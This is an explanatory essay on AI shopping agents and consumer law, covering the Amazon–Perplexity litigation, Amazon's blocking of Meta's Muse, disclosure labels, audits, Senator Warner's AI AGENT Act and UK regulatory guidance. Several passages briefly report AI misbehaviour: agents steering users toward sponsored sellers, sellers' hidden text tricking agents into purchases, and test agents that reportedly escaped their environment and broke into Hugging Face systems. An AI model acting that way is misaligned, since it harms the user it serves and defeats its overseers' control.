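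An AI agent that is loyal to its user can't buy things for them if shops refuse to deal with it. The leading legal dispute over this is about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Practical Ecommerce, Amazon alleged that Comet passed itself off as a human and broke both the store's terms and computer fraud laws. Perplexity replied that Comet acts for a person who has authorised it, and that Amazon was protecting its advertising business.

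Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then threw it out on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law punishes unauthorised access to a computer, and the judges held that when a customer sends an agent to Amazon, the customer is the one who accesses it, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place.

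The ruling concerned only a temporary order under hacking laws, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court. They did not hold that a shop must allow AI agents.

Amazon changed its approach within days. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law. The dispute is therefore still open, and it now depends partly on terms and conditions that hardly any customer has read. By accepting them, customers may have given up the right to use an agent that was supposed to read such documents for them.

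*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, concerns that a customer might share. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also compares itself to a restaurant that may decide whether to work with a delivery app. It complains, too, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, but customers who would rather not see those parts benefit from this.

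Developers risk having a shop block their agent if it identifies itself, but an agent that doesn't identify itself gives the shop a good argument for blocking it. eBay has changed its user agreement to prohibit "buy-for-me" agents that it has not approved.

Platforms were shutting out tools that help users before AI agents existed. The software engineer Tracy Chou released an app called Block Party after people harassed her online. With one button, Twitter users could block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter later ended the app's free access to its data, and the business did not survive.

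US law gives such helpers little support, for reasons that go back to the 1930s. Congress then strengthened the position of workers partly through their unions, and that of investors partly through rules for the brokers and advisers who acted for them. For consumers, a 1938 law let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. It included no support for people acting on a consumer's behalf, understandably, because ordinary shoppers had no such help at the time. Consumer law is still mostly built around one buyer dealing with one seller. Mandated disclosure fits that model because it requires the seller to inform the buyer and leaves the buyer to use the information without help.

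There are exceptions. Federal law makes credit card companies investigate disputed charges, and they may withhold the merchant's money in the meantime, so the card company has to help its customer. California's 2018 privacy law lets people collect their data in a machine-readable form that they can pass to another company.

A law meant to support AI helpers would have to guarantee them access to shops and require them to be loyal to their users. If it guaranteed only access, every shop would be open to agents like the persuading chatbot. Trustworthy agents would still be unable to buy anything if the law required loyalty but did not guarantee access.

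### A disclosure about the reader of disclosures

The main attraction of an AI reader is that people no longer have to read disclosures themselves. But a person who relies on one needs to know whether it serves her interests, and that depends on facts that only the provider holds, such as who pays it, which sellers it owns or partners with, and what instructions it has given the model. If the law makes the provider publish those facts, the user has one more disclosure to read and act on, which is the work the AI was supposed to take over. She could have a second AI read that disclosure, but she would then need to know whether the second AI serves her interests.

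People would still have to judge the agent, but that is a smaller problem than judging the hundreds of contracts and notices they meet each year, because they may choose an agent only once. The choice also matters more than any one contract. Someone who spends $10,000 a year through an agent loses $200 if steering raises what she pays by 2%. Avoiding that loss would justify twenty minutes of reading, which is more than she would have reason to spend on a single software license. A second AI would also help if it came from a company with different sources of income, because she could compare their recommendations without trusting either completely.

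Experience is a poor guide to whether an agent serves its user, however. Someone who buys a bad toaster finds out by using it, but a customer who paid 2% too much for forty things has no way to tell, and most of the e-book readers did not notice far heavier steering. Users even have to trust that an agent's settings work as described. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports a lawsuit over whether Comet's switch for controlling access to browsing history works. The allegation is unproven, and a user could not tell whether it is true by looking at the switch.

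Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. Becher was one of the two scholars who made the early case for smart readers. The labels would state which sources an agent consults, whether it favors affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Third-party auditors would verify the labels, which the public could inspect in a user-friendly format.

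The three items are not equally useful. A list of sources could be short, checkable and easy to act on. Many shoppers would want to know that an agent does not search Amazon, which may be true of several agents since September's block. The weighting of recommendations is much harder to state, because a language model has no fixed formula for choosing headphones, and any weights found by testing could change with the next update.

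The most important fact to disclose is how much an agent favors affiliated sellers, and shoppers need more than a yes or no. An auditor could measure this by copying the e-book experiment. The auditor would run thousands of purchases in a test shop, assign the affiliation at random, and count how often the agent picks an affiliated product over an equally good one. The label could then state the result in dollars, since the payday loan envelopes worked best when they stated costs that way. It could report, for example, that the agent's choices cost $3 more per $100 than the best offers it saw. Shoppers could compare that figure across agents in an app store.

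Even so, the "Sponsored" experiment is the closest test of such a label, and more than half of the people who saw its label went along with the steering. A label that people see while choosing an agent, before a chatbot starts persuading them, might work better, but nobody has shown that it does.

The audit is the more important half of the proposal because someone other than the user makes the judgment. It works only if the auditor is independent. Websites with the TRUSTe seal had P3P policies as faulty as those of other websites. If the provider picks and pays the auditor, the auditor may serve the provider rather than the user. A consumer organisation could avoid this problem by opening ordinary accounts and buying things, much as it buys household products to test. Its results would be less reliable for long-standing customers, whose agents have more information about them and may treat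 them differently from new customers.

People seem to want audits. In a 2025 survey of 4,073 American adults for Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, 51% said independent audits would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI, about as many as wanted an opt-out (53%). That trust is a reason for care, because a seal that raised trust but was based on a weak audit would leave people less protected than no seal at all.

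### Remedies that do not depend on the user

The proposals differ mainly in how much they still ask of the person they protect.

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the agent | Read it, understand it and switch agents | Few people are likely to |
| Data portability | Realise that the agent is disloyal, then switch | Makes leaving easier but gives no reason to leave |
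| Guaranteed access to shops | Choose a good agent | Lets in disloyal agents too |
| Independent audit | Nothing, if failing has consequences | The auditor may depend on the provider |
| Duty of loyalty | Nothing, if a regulator or court enforces it | Disloyalty is hard to prove |
| Liability of the business that deploys the agent | Nothing, if a regulator enforces it | Reaches unlawful conduct but not mere favoritism |

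Bartholomew and Becher also want data portability, which would let users move their preferences, purchase history and agent profile to a competitor. This would prevent a provider from holding on to people merely because its agent already has their data. But Alavi and Nozari's model used such a profile to estimate how much a customer would pay, so the rules would have to control who may receive it.

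The most developed attempt to combine access, loyalty and audits is the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. The draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). These platforms would have to provide a dedicated interface through which a customer's chosen agent could act on the same terms as the customer.

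In return, providers would register with the FTC and accept duties like those of a trustee. An agent would have to follow its user's instructions, protect her data and keep records that she can inspect. The provider could not use the data for advertising or profiling, or let the agent benefit the provider at her expense. The same duties would apply to a platform's own agent, so Amazon would have to make Alexa serve the shopper even when that meant losing a sale.

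These duties differ from disclosure in one important way: users could not waive them, so a provider could not escape them by telling users that it earns commission. In experiments, some human advisers felt freer to exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest, and a duty that still applies after disclosure removes that excuse.

The experiments suggest where the duties would be hard to apply. A provider that steered people towards sponsored books could reply that the books were as good as any others, so it had not acted at the user's expense. The bill also requires agents to respect the user's reasonable expectations, which seems a better fit, since few people expect a helper to earn commission without telling them. The headphone agents are harder to judge. They revealed what their customers would pay by representing them faithfully, and a regulator would struggle to name the act that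 broke a duty.

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that anyone can yet enforce such duties. The bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, but she argues that dependable explanations of an agent's reasons do not exist. Agents must also guess what their users want, and a purchase based on a wrong guess can look the same as one made to favor the provider.

That objection is strong for a single purchase but weaker across ten thousand. If sponsorship doesn't influence an agent's mistakes, they should favor sponsored and unsponsored sellers about equally. If they favor the sellers that pay, a regulator can act without knowing what produced any one choice. The regulator would still need access to the provider's records or well-designed test purchases, and this approach would do little for a user with a complaint about one hotel booking.

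Goodman also worries that the FTC, which decides which agents may register, would be open to political pressure, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss independent commissioners. She notes that the European Union has had trouble enforcing comparable access rules against Apple and Meta.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes further gaps in the bill, which does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or when a seller uses hidden text to trick it into a purchase. Opening platforms to outside agents also gives attackers more ways in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The bill does let platforms set security conditions and shut out malicious agents, as long as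 they report refusals to the FTC.

It would not resolve the Perplexity case either, because it does not deal with agents that operate the user's own browser as if they were the user. Under it, agents would have a separate entrance, which would make it easier for sellers to offer them different terms than they offer people.

Britain has taken a simpler route that needs no new law. On 9 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, published guidance on AI agents that businesses use with customers. As Cooley summarises it, consumer law applies to an agent as it would to a member of staff, and the business that deploys the agent is responsible, not the company that made the model. A retailer is therefore responsible if its chatbot invents a discount or hides a fee until the last page. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

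This gives the retailer a reason to test its chatbot, whether or not any customer reads a notice. But shop staff must be honest with customers without having to put their interests first, so a salesman may praise his employer's headphones as long as his claims are true. Some offences under UK law also depend on showing that a misleading act changed the customer's decision, which a regulator could establish with an experiment like the one on e-books. It would probably remain lawful for a chatbot to praise products selectively but truthfully, and that alone can influence many purchases.

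### People without a good agent

A duty of loyalty would also change who pays for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's limits on advertising and profiling to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. If a loyal agent cost $20 a month and saved its user 3% on everything she bought through it (both figures are illustrative), she would have to spend more than $8,000 a year through it to come out ahead. Households that spend less would do better with a free agent, if they could find a loyal one. The most obvious free agent is the platform's own, and whether it was loyal would depend almost entirely on how well the FTC enforced the duties against companies like Amazon.

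Access would be uneven too. A threshold of 50 million customers leaves smaller shops free to turn agents away, and a small specialist may be the only seller of a spare part or a medical device. Some people will also decline to use an agent. In the Consumer Reports survey, 42% had a negative view of the growing use of AI in financial services and 18% had a positive one. Bartholomew and Becher would give every agent an off switch for purchases that people want to make themselves, such as gifts. People who use that switch, or who never had an agent, have only the seller's own disclosures to rely on, so rules that let sellers write only for machines would harm these buyers most.
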